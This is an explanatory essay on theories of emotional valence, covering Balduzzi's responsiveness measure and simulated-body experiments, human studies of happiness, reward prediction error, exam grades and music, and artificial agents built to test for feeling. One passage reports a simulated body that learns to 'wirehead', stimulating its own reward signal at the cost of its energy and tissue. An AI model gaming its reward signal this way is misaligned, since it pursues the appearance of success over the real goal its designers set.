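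The proposal concerns the basic feeling of being a body, which need not be pleasant or unpleasant. If pleasure has the same requirements, though, controlling a body is not enough for it. A sleeper's nervous system is acting, in Ondobaka and colleagues' sense, but the sleeper feels nothing. The sleeper lacks something closer to the action model in Hesp and colleagues' theory. It is less clear how deep the self-model has to be. Severe pain can leave a person unable to think beyond the present moment, yet the pain is no less conscious.

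### Valence as a change in responsiveness

Balduzzi agrees that valence depends on interoception but explains it without predictions. His theory starts with a table called a Jacobian, which lists how much each of a system's actions would change if each of its parameters changed slightly. In a brain, the parameters would include the strengths of connections between neurons. The size of the table, ‖J‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and it measures how responsive the system is overall. Balduzzi works with the logarithm,

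λ = ln ‖J‖

A table with two entries, 3 and 4, has size 5. Halving both entries halves the size and lowers λ by 0.69, whatever the original size. If every entry falls to zero, λ is minus infinity and none of the system's actions respond any more. Balduzzi calls the set of states where this happens the terminal set, which for an animal is roughly death.

An essential variable is one that the system's actions affect, that affects the system's responsiveness, and that can drift in a direction that brings the terminal set closer. Energy reserves and the condition of tissue are examples. A system is self-sustaining if it has at least one essential variable. Its internal inputs, written u, are the signals that essential variables influence and that in turn influence responsiveness, such as the activity of pain receptors, the level of a hormone, or a forecast of the energy reserve. Valence is then

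v = ∂λ/∂u · du/dt

This is how fast the internal inputs alone are changing λ. Balduzzi uses this restriction to explain why a stroke can destroy a large area of cortex painlessly. Brain tissue has no pain receptors, so the loss lowers responsiveness without passing through an internal input. He gives a similar explanation for why general anaesthesia isn't terrible to undergo, though it brings a patient closer to the terminal set than almost anything else. The drug acts directly and also suppresses the signals.

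The definition answers part of Fernández Velasco and Loev's objection. On this definition, a heartbeat sensation has no valence if it doesn't affect overall responsiveness, and a feeling is positive or negative depending on whether the signal moves the system towards the terminal set or away from it.

In Balduzzi's model, the energy reserve E multiplies all activity by E/(E + E₀), where E₀ is a constant. Suppose E₀ is 1 and a meal adds 1 unit to the reserve. The meal raises λ by 0.29 if the reserve was 1, but by only 0.01 if it was 9. A loss also changes λ more than an equal gain does. From a reserve of 1, losing half a unit lowers λ by 0.41, while gaining half a unit raises it by 0.18.

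### Experiments on a simulated body

Balduzzi tested the definitions on a simulated body with an energy reserve, tissue that injuries could damage, and receptors that detected the damage. A neural network produced activity at each location in the body. The reserve, the tissue and the receptors then scaled this activity up or down. He ran the experiments on ten randomly generated versions.

In one experiment, he stopped the body's actions from replenishing the reserve. As the reserve ran down, the signal of its level fell too, and valence became increasingly negative. He repeated this with the signal held at its last value. The reserve ran down exactly as before and responsiveness fell with it, but valence stayed at zero. When he left the body's actions intact and lowered the signal to half the true reserve, valence fell at once. The false signal also made the body less active, and it foraged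 less. Both conditions have counterparts in people. Some people with long-standing diabetes lose the warning symptoms of low blood sugar, and hormones that signal an empty stomach can make someone hungry when their reserves are full.

A similar experiment on pain used a body with 32 locations and an injury at one of them.

| Change to the body | Valence | Damage | Human counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
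| None | Negative, mostly at the injury | Limited by withdrawal | Ordinary pain |
| No receptors | Zero | Greater, because withdrawal fails to track the injury | Congenital insensitivity to pain |
| Receptors cannot affect responsiveness | Zero | The receptors still trigger withdrawal | Pain asymbolia |
| Receptors active without an injury | Negative | None | Phantom limb pain |

Balduzzi considers asymbolia the loosest match, because people with it often fail to withdraw from harm, whereas his simulated body withdrew. He also acknowledges that these results follow from the definitions and from settings he chose by hand. If valence is defined as change that comes through a signal, blocking the signal was bound to remove it. The experiments show that one formula can reproduce several seemingly unrelated clinical conditions, but they aren't independent evidence that the formula describes what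 patients feel.

The later experiments are more informative because the body learned how its receptors should affect its activity. The learning rule rewarded it for preserving its energy and tissue. It learned to guard the injured part and to rest its whole body, and it rested more when repairs took more energy. Since resting lowers responsiveness, injuries that took more energy to repair came to hurt more. Balduzzi had made it possible for receptors to affect the whole body, but the body learned the direction and strength of the effect.

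When food was scarce, all ten bodies learned to rest less after an injury if they were hungry. The valence from the pain receptors weakened, but the total hardly changed because the injury now deepened their hunger. The hungry bodies also lost more tissue.

In another version, the learning rule rewarded the body for raising λ itself, including the part of λ that its receptors controlled. The body learned to become more active everywhere when injured. Valence was strongly positive at first, but then the reserve collapsed, the body lost its tissue, and cumulative valence dropped far below that of the other bodies. Balduzzi calls this body a "wirehead", meaning a system that stimulates its own reward signal instead of obtaining what the signal stands for. On Balduzzi's theory, then, a system can learn to pursue feeling good at the expense of being in good condition.

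### Some feelings that do not fit easily

Drowsiness can be very pleasant, even though a drowsy person is becoming less responsive. If a signal of a full stomach helps make someone drowsy after lunch, then on Balduzzi's theory that part of its effect should count as unpleasant. He could answer that the same signal raises responsiveness in some other way, but he would need to show that this increase is larger than the decrease.

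Lasting pain is a problem for Balduzzi's theory, which holds that a constant signal produces no valence. He cites evidence that weak, steady pain fades while stronger pain intensifies, and he accepts that pain that persisted under constant signals would count against the theory. Under this theory, pain that lasts for years seems to require signals that keep lowering responsiveness throughout, while some unfelt process keeps restoring it.

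Music also remains hard to explain. In the simulated body, changes in how the network responds to outside events have no valence, so a sonata could be pleasant only by affecting an internal input, such as a hormone or a forecast of the body's reserves. The theory permits this, since drugs and false alarms can also change internal inputs without changing the body's actual condition. But that puts the pleasure of music in the same class as the relief an opioid gives while an injury gets worse.

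### A system that keeps itself going

Balduzzi's theory works without a generative model, so unlike Hesp and colleagues' theory, it doesn't require an action model. A signal of the current energy reserve is enough as an internal input, though a forecast can also serve as one. In one experiment, a cue that predicted a loss of energy made valence negative before the loss arrived.

The theory brings in action in a different way, because a self-sustaining system runs down unless it acts to restore itself. Language models fail this test because their power comes from elsewhere and nothing they do affects the supply. The computer that ran his simulations fails for the same reason, and he applies the theory to the simulated bodies, not the computer. A robot that recharges its own battery also fails if it stays fully responsive until the battery cuts out. It would pass if it had learned to recharge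 and its responsiveness declined smoothly as a signal of its charge fell.

The formal definition of an essential variable is looser than this description. It requires that the system's actions affect the variable and that the variable can run down, but not that any action can restore it. A toy car that slows as it drains its battery would qualify, although it can do nothing to recharge. Balduzzi's remarks about robots suggest that he would want to exclude the car, and he could do so by requiring that at least one available action move the system away from the terminal set. This condition would also exclude a sealed device that runs on its own battery, which the definition as written could count as self-sustaining just because its activity uses up its charge.

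A device that draws all its power from the mains and has nothing else to maintain fails under either version. Its builder could not give it pleasure by using a dial to make it more responsive. Balduzzi considers a system with such a dial and concludes that it has no valence, whereas the same change would produce valence if the system set the dial itself, based on a signal of its own reserve.

Balduzzi counts even the firing of a neuron as an action, so the actions that keep a system going need not be visible. A device with no outputs could in principle sustain itself if its internal activity helped maintain something its responsiveness depended on.

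Such a device would also have to be a single subject. Balduzzi's companion paper, *Differential Functionalism* (2026), proposes a measure of how hard a system is to split, which is zero if its parts don't interact. An animal whose sight never interacted with its hearing would score zero. Balduzzi applies the measure to physical interactions and argues that computer hardware fragments them by storing values in memory and breaking calculations into separate blocks. Two devices could therefore run the same program and maintain themselves equally well, but only one might have valence.

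## What do experiments on people show?

Most of the support for these theories so far has come from arguments, simulations and clinical cases. Researchers have also asked healthy people how they feel as events turn out better or worse than expected. The results are hard to interpret because a simpler theory often explains them equally well. In that theory, people feel good when their reward prediction error is positive and bad when it is negative. This error is the reward they got minus the reward they expected, so a gambler who expected £1 and got £2 has an error of +£1. The simpler theory requires an expectation about rewards, but no free energy or ranking of plans. Evidence that favours the newer theories over it has to come from cases where their predictions differ.

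### Happiness during a gambling game

Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, scanned 26 people who each made 150 choices between a certain sum and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. Those who chose the gamble saw the result six seconds later. After every two or three choices, participants moved a cursor to show how happy they were. The equation that best fitted their ratings was

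happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ CRⱼ + w₂ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ EVⱼ + w₃ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ RPEⱼ

Each sum runs over every trial j up to the current trial, t. CR is the certain amount, if the person took it. EV is the average payout of the gamble, if they gambled instead, and RPE is the actual result minus that average. The constant w₀ is the person's baseline happiness, and the other weights show how strongly each quantity affects happiness. The factor γ (here a rate of forgetting, not the precision of policies) makes older trials count for less. It averaged 0.61, so a trial five rounds back had 8% of the influence of the latest one.

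All three weights were positive, and w₃ was larger than w₂. Suppose someone takes a gamble that pays either £2 or nothing, so that EV is £1. Winning adds w₂ + w₃ to their happiness, while getting nothing adds w₂ − w₃, which is negative. If the possible outcomes had been nothing and a loss of £2, getting nothing would have made them happier. Participants' money grew from £20 to an average of £28.51 over the session, but their happiness did not rise.

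Rutledge and colleagues found the same pattern again in 18,420 people who played for points on their phones. A preregistered replication mostly confirmed the results, according to FORRT's replication atlas entry, *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*. *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* also reports a larger weight for prediction errors than for expected values in laboratory, online and clinical samples.

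At even odds, a win and a loss are equally surprising, but a win raises happiness and a loss lowers it. This counts against Joffily and Coricelli's definition if the player's generative model contains only the odds. Pattisapu and colleagues' measure avoids the problem because it includes preferences. However, it is very close to a reward prediction error, so the gambling results support both.

These results fit Hesp and colleagues' theory less well. The players knew the odds, so a lucky win gave them no reason to trust their judgement more, but they felt happier anyway. The theory also says that every policy an agent considers contributes to affective charge, but adding terms for the options people turned down didn't improve the equation enough to justify the extra complexity. This second result is weaker evidence, because the game played out only the gambles people chose, which gave them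 little opportunity for regret.

### Pleasures that contain no surprise

Guaranteed sums made people happier, even though players already knew what they would get and so had no prediction error at the outcome. Happiness therefore does not depend only on that error. In a further experiment with 21 people, half the chosen gambles ended with a message that the outcome had been added to the total, without revealing what it was. Gambles with a higher expected value still raised happiness.

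These results suggest that an expectation can be pleasant by itself, as Fernández Velasco and Loev propose. When Rutledge and colleagues did reveal the outcome, a higher expectation made a given result feel worse, which fits Van de Cruys's view that expectations act as a standard. Expectations seem to have both effects, at different moments, but the second is stronger overall, since w₃ is larger than w₂.

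A defender of the reward-prediction-error account could say that the error occurred when the offer appeared, before any money arrived. A player who didn't know what the next trial would bring might find a certain £1 better than the offer they were expecting. These experiments therefore show that an outcome can be pleasant without being surprising when it arrives, but they don't test a pleasure that someone has fully expected all along, such as the same breakfast every morning.

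### Does learning matter more than the prize?

Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, separated the size of a reward from what people could learn from it. Their 75 participants repeatedly chose which of two cars to back in a race. They could see how many points they would get if each car won, but had to learn which car won more often. In a stable version, the better car won 80% of the time. In a volatile version, the cars' chances of winning swapped every 20 races. The points varied at random, so they affected which car was worth backing but couldn't be used to predict which would win.

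Blain and Rutledge compared reward prediction errors with probability prediction errors, which ignore the points at stake. If someone thinks a car has a 0.8 probability of winning, a win produces a probability error of +0.2 and a loss produces an error of −0.8. Happiness followed the probability errors more closely in both versions, even though people took the points into account when they chose.

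The best of these models also included the estimated probability itself. With the average weights from the stable version, winning with a car that had a 0.8 chance raises happiness by 0.49 standard deviations, and winning at even odds raises it by 0.66. The less expected win is more pleasant, which fits poorly with a theory in which pleasure comes from confirmed predictions. The more expected win still raises happiness, though, and nearly half of that increase comes from the expectation.

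This is some of the better evidence against an account based on the size of rewards. It fits Hesp and colleagues' idea more easily, because a win is evidence for the plan of backing that car, however many points the win is worth. But a model that counted only wins and losses, without expectations, fitted the ratings nearly as well in the stable version and about equally well in the volatile one, so the ratings may just reflect that people like winning.

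Another finding is hard to reconcile with Joffily and Coricelli's model, in which valence sets the learning rate. People learned about three times as fast in the volatile version as in the other (average learning rates of 0.47 and 0.16), but their happiness reflected roughly the same number of past races in both. People whose happiness reacted more strongly to errors did not learn any faster, either. Feelings may still help people learn, but in this experiment they did not adjust to volatility as beliefs did.

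### Scanning for confidence in a plan

Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2014), in *The Dopaminergic Midbrain Encodes the Expected Certainty about Desired Outcomes*, looked for the precision of policies in the brain. They analysed scans of 24 people who played a waiting game. Each game began with a small offer of 9 to 35 pence. Players could accept it or wait for an offer of 80 pence, at the risk of losing the small offer and getting nothing. As a game went on, the 80-pence offer became less likely and losing the small one became more likely.

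In their model, precision is

γ = α / (1 − V)

where α is the person's prior tendency to be confident and V is the average value of the plans, given the current situation. V plays much the same part as the negative of average G, and its maximum is zero. With α at 18, close to the average in the sample, a V of −0.2 gives a precision of 15, while a V of −2 gives 6. Confidence therefore jumps when the high offer arrives and drops when the offer disappears. People with a higher α also waited longer.

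Activity in the midbrain regions that contain most dopamine cells rose and fell with this estimate of precision. However, affective charge is the *change* in precision, and the tests for changes were not significant after correction for the number of brain locations examined. Schwartenbeck and colleagues could not measure dopamine directly and reported no ratings of how participants felt. The study supports a link between midbrain activity and confidence in plans, but it doesn't show that a rise in confidence is pleasant.

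Schwartenbeck and colleagues' experiment also does not rule out reward prediction errors. When they added expected value and the current offer to the analysis, precision still explained some midbrain activity that those two did not. They left reward prediction errors out of the comparison, arguing that such errors serve to learn values through repeated experience and that their players had trained until there was nothing left to learn. But Rutledge and colleagues' game did not require learning either, and activity in the ventral striatum, a major target of dopamine cells, still followed the pattern of a reward prediction error. When the outcome appeared, this activity rose with the reward and fell with the expectation. It also correlated with how happy people later said they were.

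A more recent study, *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making*, recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 25 people while they chose between two options. An active-inference model explained their choices better than a reinforcement-learning model, and activity at the front of the brain reflected expected free energy (G). This supports active inference as a theory of how people choose, but it doesn't show whether they feel changes in G.

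Drug experiments come closer to testing feeling. Blain and Rutledge describe earlier work in which raising dopamine made small rewards in a gambling task feel about as good as larger ones. They say the effect was limited to rewards, whereas *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* says the drug amplified the effect of prediction errors on happiness. Either way, dopamine can change how people feel about particular outcomes even if it doesn't change their general mood, as in Liggins and colleagues' experiment. This is equally compatible with affective charge and the simpler account.

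### Is faster progress pleasant?

None of these experiments measured how fast error was falling, so they test Van de Cruys's theory only indirectly. One could test it more directly by giving people a perceptual task and varying both how easy each trial is and how easy they expect it to be. *Reward Prediction Errors, Not Expectations Or Outcomes, Drive Emotional Valence* re-examines an experiment of this kind. In the original results, people felt better when they expected an easy trial and when a trial was easy, but not when it was easier than expected. These results are evidence against valence as r − r̂, but would fit a theory in which actual and expected progress are each pleasant.

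The new study modified the task and reached the opposite conclusion. It accounted for surprises about whole blocks of trials as well as single trials, and for how the effects of surprises changed over time. With these included, surprises explained people's feelings, while expectations and outcomes had negligible effects of their own. The result therefore depends heavily on which expectations the researcher includes, much as Joffily and Coricelli's theory depends on which levels of the model are included.

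Even the new result doesn't clearly favour the rate theory. If an easy trial counts as a reward, a trial that is easier than expected produces both a positive reward prediction error and faster progress than expected. Separating the two would require people to make unexpectedly fast progress towards understanding something they would rather not know, like the patient's test result.

### Exam grades and feelings that last for hours

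Grades matter much more to students than a few pounds do to gamblers. *The highs and lows of expectation in the real world* (University of Miami, 2020) describes how William Villano, Aaron Heller and colleagues followed 249 psychology students. The students said what grade they expected, then replied to repeated text messages asking how they felt, both before and after they saw their actual grade. Their feelings depended much more on the gap between the expected and actual grades than on the actual grade, and unhappiness lasted longer than happiness.

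A larger study of chemistry students, Villano and Heller's *Depression is associated with blunted affective responses to naturalistic reward prediction errors* (2024), measured how much longer. Within half an hour of the exam, the researchers asked students what grade they expected. After looking at their result, students received a survey every 45 minutes for about eight hours. The changes below are in positive feeling, measured in standard deviations from each student's usual level.

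| Grade compared with expectation | On seeing the grade | After 7.5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points higher | +0.71 | +0.14 |
| 15 points lower | −1.94 | −0.65 |

So a bad surprise had more than twice the immediate effect of an equally large good one. Hesp and colleagues' theory predicts this asymmetry if the students were already fairly confident in their plans. But the simpler account can also fit the figures if people give losses more weight than gains, as they often seem to do.

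The duration of the feeling is harder to explain with any kind of momentary error. A student takes in a grade within seconds, after which the free energy due to the surprise has presumably stopped changing, but the feeling lasts all afternoon. The student may still be working out what the grade means, for instance whether medical school is still realistic. Or the lasting feeling may be closer to Hesp and colleagues' inferred valence, which changes more slowly than affective charge. In a preliminary conference report, *Negative Reward Prediction Errors Shift Mood but Do Not Selectively Drive Frustration*, blocks of trials reliably shifted people's mood, while single disappointments did not specifically produce frustration or sadness. This is consistent with inferred valence, but Rutledge and colleagues' forgetting factor would also make a feeling outlast its cause, without any inference about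 how one is doing.

These students chose when to look at their grades, but by then they could no longer change them. Their pleasure at the result therefore didn't depend on acting at that moment. It could still have depended on a model of action, because the grade reflected how they had studied and affected what they could do next.

### Music, where the listener has nothing to choose

Experiments with music distinguish between the theories better than experiments with money, because the listener wins nothing and cannot influence which chord comes next. In *Uncertainty and Surprise Jointly Predict Musical Pleasure*, Cheung and colleagues (2019) used a statistical model of 80,000 chords from American hit songs to estimate how uncertain a listener would be just before each chord and how surprising the chord would then be. They removed the lyrics and melodies so that participants would not recognise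 the songs and respond to their memories instead (Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences, *The Science of a Billboard Hit Song*, 2019).

Listeners gave high ratings to surprising chords when they could be fairly sure what was coming, and to unsurprising chords when they could not.

The second kind fits Van de Cruys's theory well. Suppose a listener gives one chord a probability of 0.4 and four others 0.15 each. On average, they should expect a surprise of 1.50. If the most likely chord comes, the surprise is only 0.92, so they have predicted better than expected. The first kind does not fit. If the listener gives one chord 0.9 and another 0.1, the expected surprise is 0.33, but the unlikely chord has a surprise of 2.30. The listener has predicted much worse than expected, yet enjoys the chord. A defender of the theory could say that the listener enjoys quickly making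 sense of the strange chord, as with a joke. This remains a guess, because the model measured only the surprise.

Predictable chords in predictable passages were in neither favoured group, even though listeners predict them well throughout. This is evidence against any theory that equates pleasure with a low level of prediction error. The result also suggests why perfect prediction might be dull, but the study didn't test boredom directly. Rate theories can accommodate the result, since a listener who already predicts well has little room to improve.

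*Surprise-related activation in the nucleus accumbens interacts with music-induced pleasantness* reports that surprises in three natural pieces of music sometimes raised pleasantness and sometimes lowered it, so surprise alone doesn't determine whether music feels good. In *Cognitive and sensory expectations independently shape musical expectancy and pleasure*, listeners' long-term knowledge of musical structure and their short-term expectations about sound each helped to predict how pleasant chords were. The second result gives some support to Joffily and Coricelli's decision to treat levels separately, though it doesn't show that free energy was falling at the levels that produced pleasure.

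One could still describe musical pleasure as a reward prediction error by treating a good chord as a reward, but the brain evidence for this is mixed. Cheung and colleagues found that activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, reflected only the listener's uncertainty and not the combination that predicted pleasure. By contrast, the editorial *The musical brain, volume II* summarises an experiment by Gold and colleagues in which activity in the ventral striatum correlated with how much people liked a piece.

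Successful processing can also be pleasant when no music or money is involved. Fernández Velasco and Loev cite an experiment in which people saw three words that either suggested a fourth ("salt", "deep" and "foam" suggest "sea") or had nothing in common. The connected words increased activity in the muscle used for smiling and relaxed the one used for frowning. No external reward depended on noticing the connection, so prediction-based theories explain the result more naturally than an account limited to external rewards. However, facial muscle activity is only an indirect sign of pleasure.

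The listening experiments and the exam results are strong evidence that people can feel pleasure without choosing anything. They provide much weaker evidence about whether choosing changes how an outcome feels. *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility* reports that participants were happier when their rewards were larger, but this correlation pools trials in which the participant chose with trials in which a partner chose, so it cannot isolate the effect of choosing.

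A cleaner experiment would give two people the same wins and losses but let only one of them choose. Hesp and colleagues' theory implies that the outcomes should produce little or no affective charge in the person who doesn't choose, if they are irrelevant to that person's plans. Joffily and Coricelli's definition implies no difference between the two people if their predictions match. This experiment still would not test a stronger version of the action requirement, because the person who only receives outcomes still has a body to regulate and has spent a lifetime modelling their own actions.

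## What do artificial agents built on these theories show?

The designers of an artificial agent decide what it needs, what it can sense and what it can do, whereas nobody can take away an adult's body or experience of acting to see whether they still feel pleasure. Solms's research team is building an agent based on his theory that feelings settle choices between competing needs. In *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026) propose testing the agent for feelings with a method from animal research. They predict that it would pass, but they report no experiment.

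### An agent with three needs

Solms describes the agent's simulated world in PRISM's *Mark Solms* (2025), an episode of a podcast about machine consciousness. The agent has to meet three needs while changing seasons move the resources around. Hodson, Grimbly and colleagues describe an early version in detail in *Sophisticated Learning* (2023). Its world was a grid of 100 cells containing food, water and a place to sleep. The season had a 5% chance of changing at each step. The agent could see the season only from a hill in the middle of the grid, and had to explore to learn where each resource was in each season. It died if it went 22 steps without food, 20 without water or 25 without sleep. The longer it had gone without a resource, the more strongly it preferred that resource.

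Hodson and colleagues tested a planning method that considers what the agent would learn from each action. For example, an agent that finds food without knowing the season might then climb the hill to see the current season, because that would help it work out which season it had found the food in. By the 40th trial, agents that planned this way survived for 40.8 steps on average. Agents using an earlier active-inference method survived for 37.7, and Bayesian reinforcement learners, which plan ahead to maximise reward, survived for 30.3.

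These figures are evidence of better planning, but not of feeling. The early agent had no variable for affect, and the reinforcement learners managed the same three needs in the same world, although less well. Death also didn't erase what an agent had learned, which carried over into its next life.

Hodson and colleagues' agent had exact information about its hunger. The 2026 agent has to infer its hunger from limited observations, which it receives from separate programs that simulate its body and surroundings. It can affect the simulated body and surroundings only by sending back actions. Solms and colleagues call this boundary a Markov blanket, the states through which the inside and outside of a system influence each other. The agent infers which need is most pressing, given the opportunities around it, and chooses a policy to meet that need. It adjusts its confidence in the policy as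 results come in, while handling its other needs with fixed confidence. Solms and colleagues identify the agent's affect with changes in its confidence that it is on course to survive.

They don't give an equation for this. In *Affective Active Inference and Precision Estimation*, a master's thesis supervised by a member of the team, Timmer (2024) applied Solms and Friston's precision equation to Hydar, a simulated microscopic animal that needs food and a suitable temperature. When Timmer added noise to each of Hydar's external senses in turn, its precision estimates closely followed the noise. Hydar also succeeded in prioritising its needs, which Timmer takes as support for Solms's theory. But this shows only that changes in precision can rank needs, not whether those changes feel like anything.

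On one reading of Hesp and colleagues' theory, the 2026 agent might have no valence. Hesp and colleagues' maze agent had an upper level that it used to infer how well things were going. Solms and colleagues say that the 2026 agent does not represent its own uncertainty, so it has nothing like that level. If valence is the state inferred there, an agent can gain and lose confidence without having valence.

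### A test for fish

Animals tend to spend more time in places where they have found food. Solms and colleagues accept that this conditioned place preference can be explained without consciousness, because evolution has equipped animals to seek nutrition. *Hedonic* place preference is harder to explain this way. Zebrafish also come to prefer the part of a tank where researchers have given them cocaine or morphine, which do not feed them and which their ancestors never evolved to seek. The natural explanation is that the fish like how the drug makes them feel. In an informal vote at a 2024 conference on non-human consciousness in Kathmandu, the invited experts chose hedonic place preference as the test that provides the most compelling evidence that a non-human agent is conscious.

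Robinson and Berridge's distinction between wanting and liking weakens the evidence. Cocaine acts strongly on dopamine, so a zebrafish might be drawn back to the place where it received the drug even if it never enjoyed it. Solms and colleagues write that the fish "like" or "want" the feeling, but where a fish swims cannot show which.

The agent can't take cocaine, so Solms and colleagues propose a substitute. An experimenter takes a signal that has reliably led the agent to something it needs, such as food, and presents it in a place with no food. The agent should infer that it has a chance to eat, give priority to its hunger and go there. Solms and colleagues expect it to keep returning until its real hunger grows enough to outweigh the misleading signal.

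This differs from the zebrafish test because the agent's signal used to indicate food. Cocaine never provided the zebrafish with food, which is why ordinary conditioning seems a poor explanation of their behaviour. An animal that keeps visiting an empty feeder is showing the ordinary kind of place preference, which Solms and colleagues themselves do not count as evidence of consciousness. They could answer that cocaine also works by triggering signals that normally accompany something useful. But then the fish may also just be following a misleading signal, which would make their behaviour weaker evidence of feeling than it seemed.

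### Could a learned value produce the same behaviour?

A very simple program can behave like this. Suppose it gives every place a value, starting at 0. After each visit, it moves the value a fifth of the way towards 1 if it found food and a fifth of the way towards 0 if it didn't. After ten meals in one place, that place has a value of 0.89. If the food then runs out and the next best place has a value of 0.3, the program will go back five more times before the other place has the higher value. If a faulty sensor keeps reporting food, it will go back for ever. Few people would think this arithmetic involves pleasure.

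Solms and colleagues anticipate the objection that their test would only show a hijacked reward signal. They reply that the same description fits human addiction, and that it would be unreasonable to expect behaviour with no mechanism behind it. This is a good answer to the claim that having a mechanism rules out feeling, but it doesn't address the claim that a mechanism without feeling would produce the same behaviour.

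They accept that this could happen. They imagine a "zombie", an agent without experience, whose faulty sensor registers cocaine as nutritious. It would pass the test, though it would soon run out of fuel. They conclude that passing is not enough and that the question has to be settled by examining the mechanism. The behaviour then adds little, since anyone who can inspect the program already knows the mechanism.

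Solms and colleagues argue from the mechanism that the agent never has direct access to its body or its world, so its beliefs about its needs can be wrong and are in that sense subjective. They add that an agent with perfect access to its own condition would have no room for subjectivity. However, a weather-forecasting program also works from incomplete measurements and reaches uncertain, sometimes false conclusions. Solms and colleagues can reply that the program has no needs. That is a real difference, but it means that limited access isn't enough for feeling. The argument then depends on the claim that uncertainty about one's *needs* is felt, and the test was meant to provide evidence for that claim.

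A test devised for animals is also weaker evidence of feeling in an agent whose designers know about the test in advance. Zebrafish seek cocaine although nobody designed them to, and the case for their having feelings also draws on their resemblance to people, since all vertebrates have separate brain circuits for eating out of hunger and eating for taste. Solms wants researchers to agree on a set of tests beforehand, so that critics cannot demand more each time the agent passes. In 2025 he expected it to pass some of the main tests within three to five years. Agreeing in advance would be fairer to the team, but the team would then know exactly which behaviour to produce.

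The simulated world may be more useful for studying people. According to PRISM, Solms's team is developing a virtual-reality version in which participants move through a similar environment and report their feelings. If their reports followed the changes in confidence that the model predicts, this would support the theory's account of human valence, whether or not the agent feels anything.

### Adding an affect signal to an agent

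In *ReCoN-Ipsundrum*, Sanyal (2026) directly tested what an affect signal does by comparing three versions of a simple agent, only one of which had the signal. None of them learned. The first was a basic version that reacted to what it sensed. The second added a feedback loop that made sensations persist, an idea from the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey's theory of sentience. The third had both the loop and an affect signal. Harmful sensations drained its internal budget, pleasant ones replenished it, and valence measured how close the budget was to its set point.

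| Measure | Basic | With loop | With loop and affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in choices of a scenic route when it, and not the dull route, was the familiar one | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Times the agent stopped to look around in 200 steps of free play | About 1 | About 1 | 31 |
| Steps of cautious planning after a painful contact | 5 | 5 | 90 |
| Contacts with hazards on the way to a goal in a grid world | 14.3 | 2.5 | 0.3 |

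For the third measure, Sanyal forced the agent to touch a hazard once, moved it to safety and recorded what it planned to do over the next 200 steps. The loop made the sensation linger in the second version, but only the affect signal made the agent stay cautious.

The third agent preferred the scenic route because of how Sanyal had built it, though an observer might well describe it as fond of the view and shaken by the pain. Its formula for choosing actions gave valence a large positive weight, while the other two versions treated pleasant sensations as neutral and so had no way to register the scenery as good. Sanyal acknowledges this and does not count the results as evidence of consciousness. The scenic-route result is also the least certain of the four. The 95% interval for the drop of 0.07 runs from −0.02 to 0.16, so the basic agents may not have differed from the third.

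Sanyal also disabled the feedback loop partway through some runs, which reduced the lingering sensation by 28% in the version with affect. Sanyal did not switch off the affect signal mid-run, so the evidence about affect comes from comparing separate versions. That comparison shows that the signal changed what the agent did, but any number with a large weight in the formula would do the same, whether or not it was labeled "affect".

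### Does the agent have to be alive?

All of this assumes that a computer program could have feelings if it ran the right process. The neuroscientist Anil Seth doubts that, and in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) he defends biological naturalism, the view that only living systems, and perhaps not all of them, are conscious.

Part of Seth's case is that simulating something usually doesn't produce it. For example, a computer that forecasts rain doesn't make anything wet. To the objection that a simulated agent would feel wet in the simulated rain, Seth replies that this presupposes that computation is enough for experience. He also argues that living things have a special stake in their own regulation. A cell constantly rebuilds its own parts, including those that do the regulating, whereas a computer produces only outputs. In a living brain, then, what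 the system does may be inseparable from what it is made of.

Solms and colleagues reply that Seth grounds feeling in active inference, self-regulation and self-production, functions that do not depend on any particular material. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's article, Kleiner likewise argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. Solms and colleagues add that Seth allows that a robot with real needs for energy and physical integrity could be "artificially alive" and conscious.

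That concession supports the case for a future robot more than the case for the present agent. A robot with a flat battery stops working, but when the agent runs out of food, a number in a program crosses a limit and the computer is unaffected. Solms and colleagues say that their agent, unlike a language model, moves towards its own oblivion if it misjudges its needs. This is true within the simulation, but they and Seth disagree about whether anything in a simulation can be at stake. Someone can accept that feeling doesn't depend on biological material and still think that it requires a physical system that could break down.

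### Action without movement

The agent's makers do not require physical movement. Solms intends to put the finished design into a robot, but he thinks the computational problems should be worked out in virtual agents first. For now, an action is a set of numbers that one part of the program sends to another. It counts as an action because it changes the simulated body and world, and therefore what the agent senses next.

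A sealed computer could run the agent and its world together, with no motors and no connection to anything else. Seen from outside, the computer would fit the description of a non-acting generator, even though the agent inside it would be acting all the time. Whether the system acts depends on whether one draws the boundary around the computer or around the agent.

Solms and colleagues are less clear about whether the agent needs to act even in this virtual sense. They write that the agent should feel good when it can take an action that it infers will bring it closer to its preferred state, which makes pleasure depend on having an action available. But they also suggest that an agent may feel something if an outside force pushes it away from that state and it has to infer its condition under uncertainty. An agent could make that inference with its actions disconnected. Its designers could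 easily test whether its confidence still rose and fell, but the test wouldn't help them tell whether it felt anything.

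## Can a system be pleased without end?

If valence is the rate at which free energy, F, is falling, a system can be pleased only while F can still fall. This limit would matter to anyone who manufactured pleasure, since they would presumably want it to last.

### Adding up the falls and rises

Total valence over a period is the sum of its momentary values. On Joffily and Coricelli's definition, each of these is the negative of F's rate of change, so the sum depends only on where F starts and finishes:

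total valence from 0 to T = ∫ (−dF/dt) dt = F(0) − F(T)

This result follows from Joffily and Coricelli's definition, though they don't state it. Suppose a device's F falls from 5 to 1 over four seconds, then returns to 5 in one second. Its valence is +1 for four seconds and −4 for the fifth. The device is pleased 80 per cent of the time, but its valence sums to zero over every cycle.

F also has a floor. When observations fall into distinct categories, such as wet and dry, surprise can't be less than zero, and F can't be less than surprise. A device that starts with an F of 5 can therefore gain at most +5 over the rest of its existence. It could be pleased for ever by halving its F every hour, but ever more faintly. F has no ceiling, so displeasure has no such limit. (For continuous quantities such as temperature, F can go below zero, and the floor depends on how precise the device's signals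 can become.)

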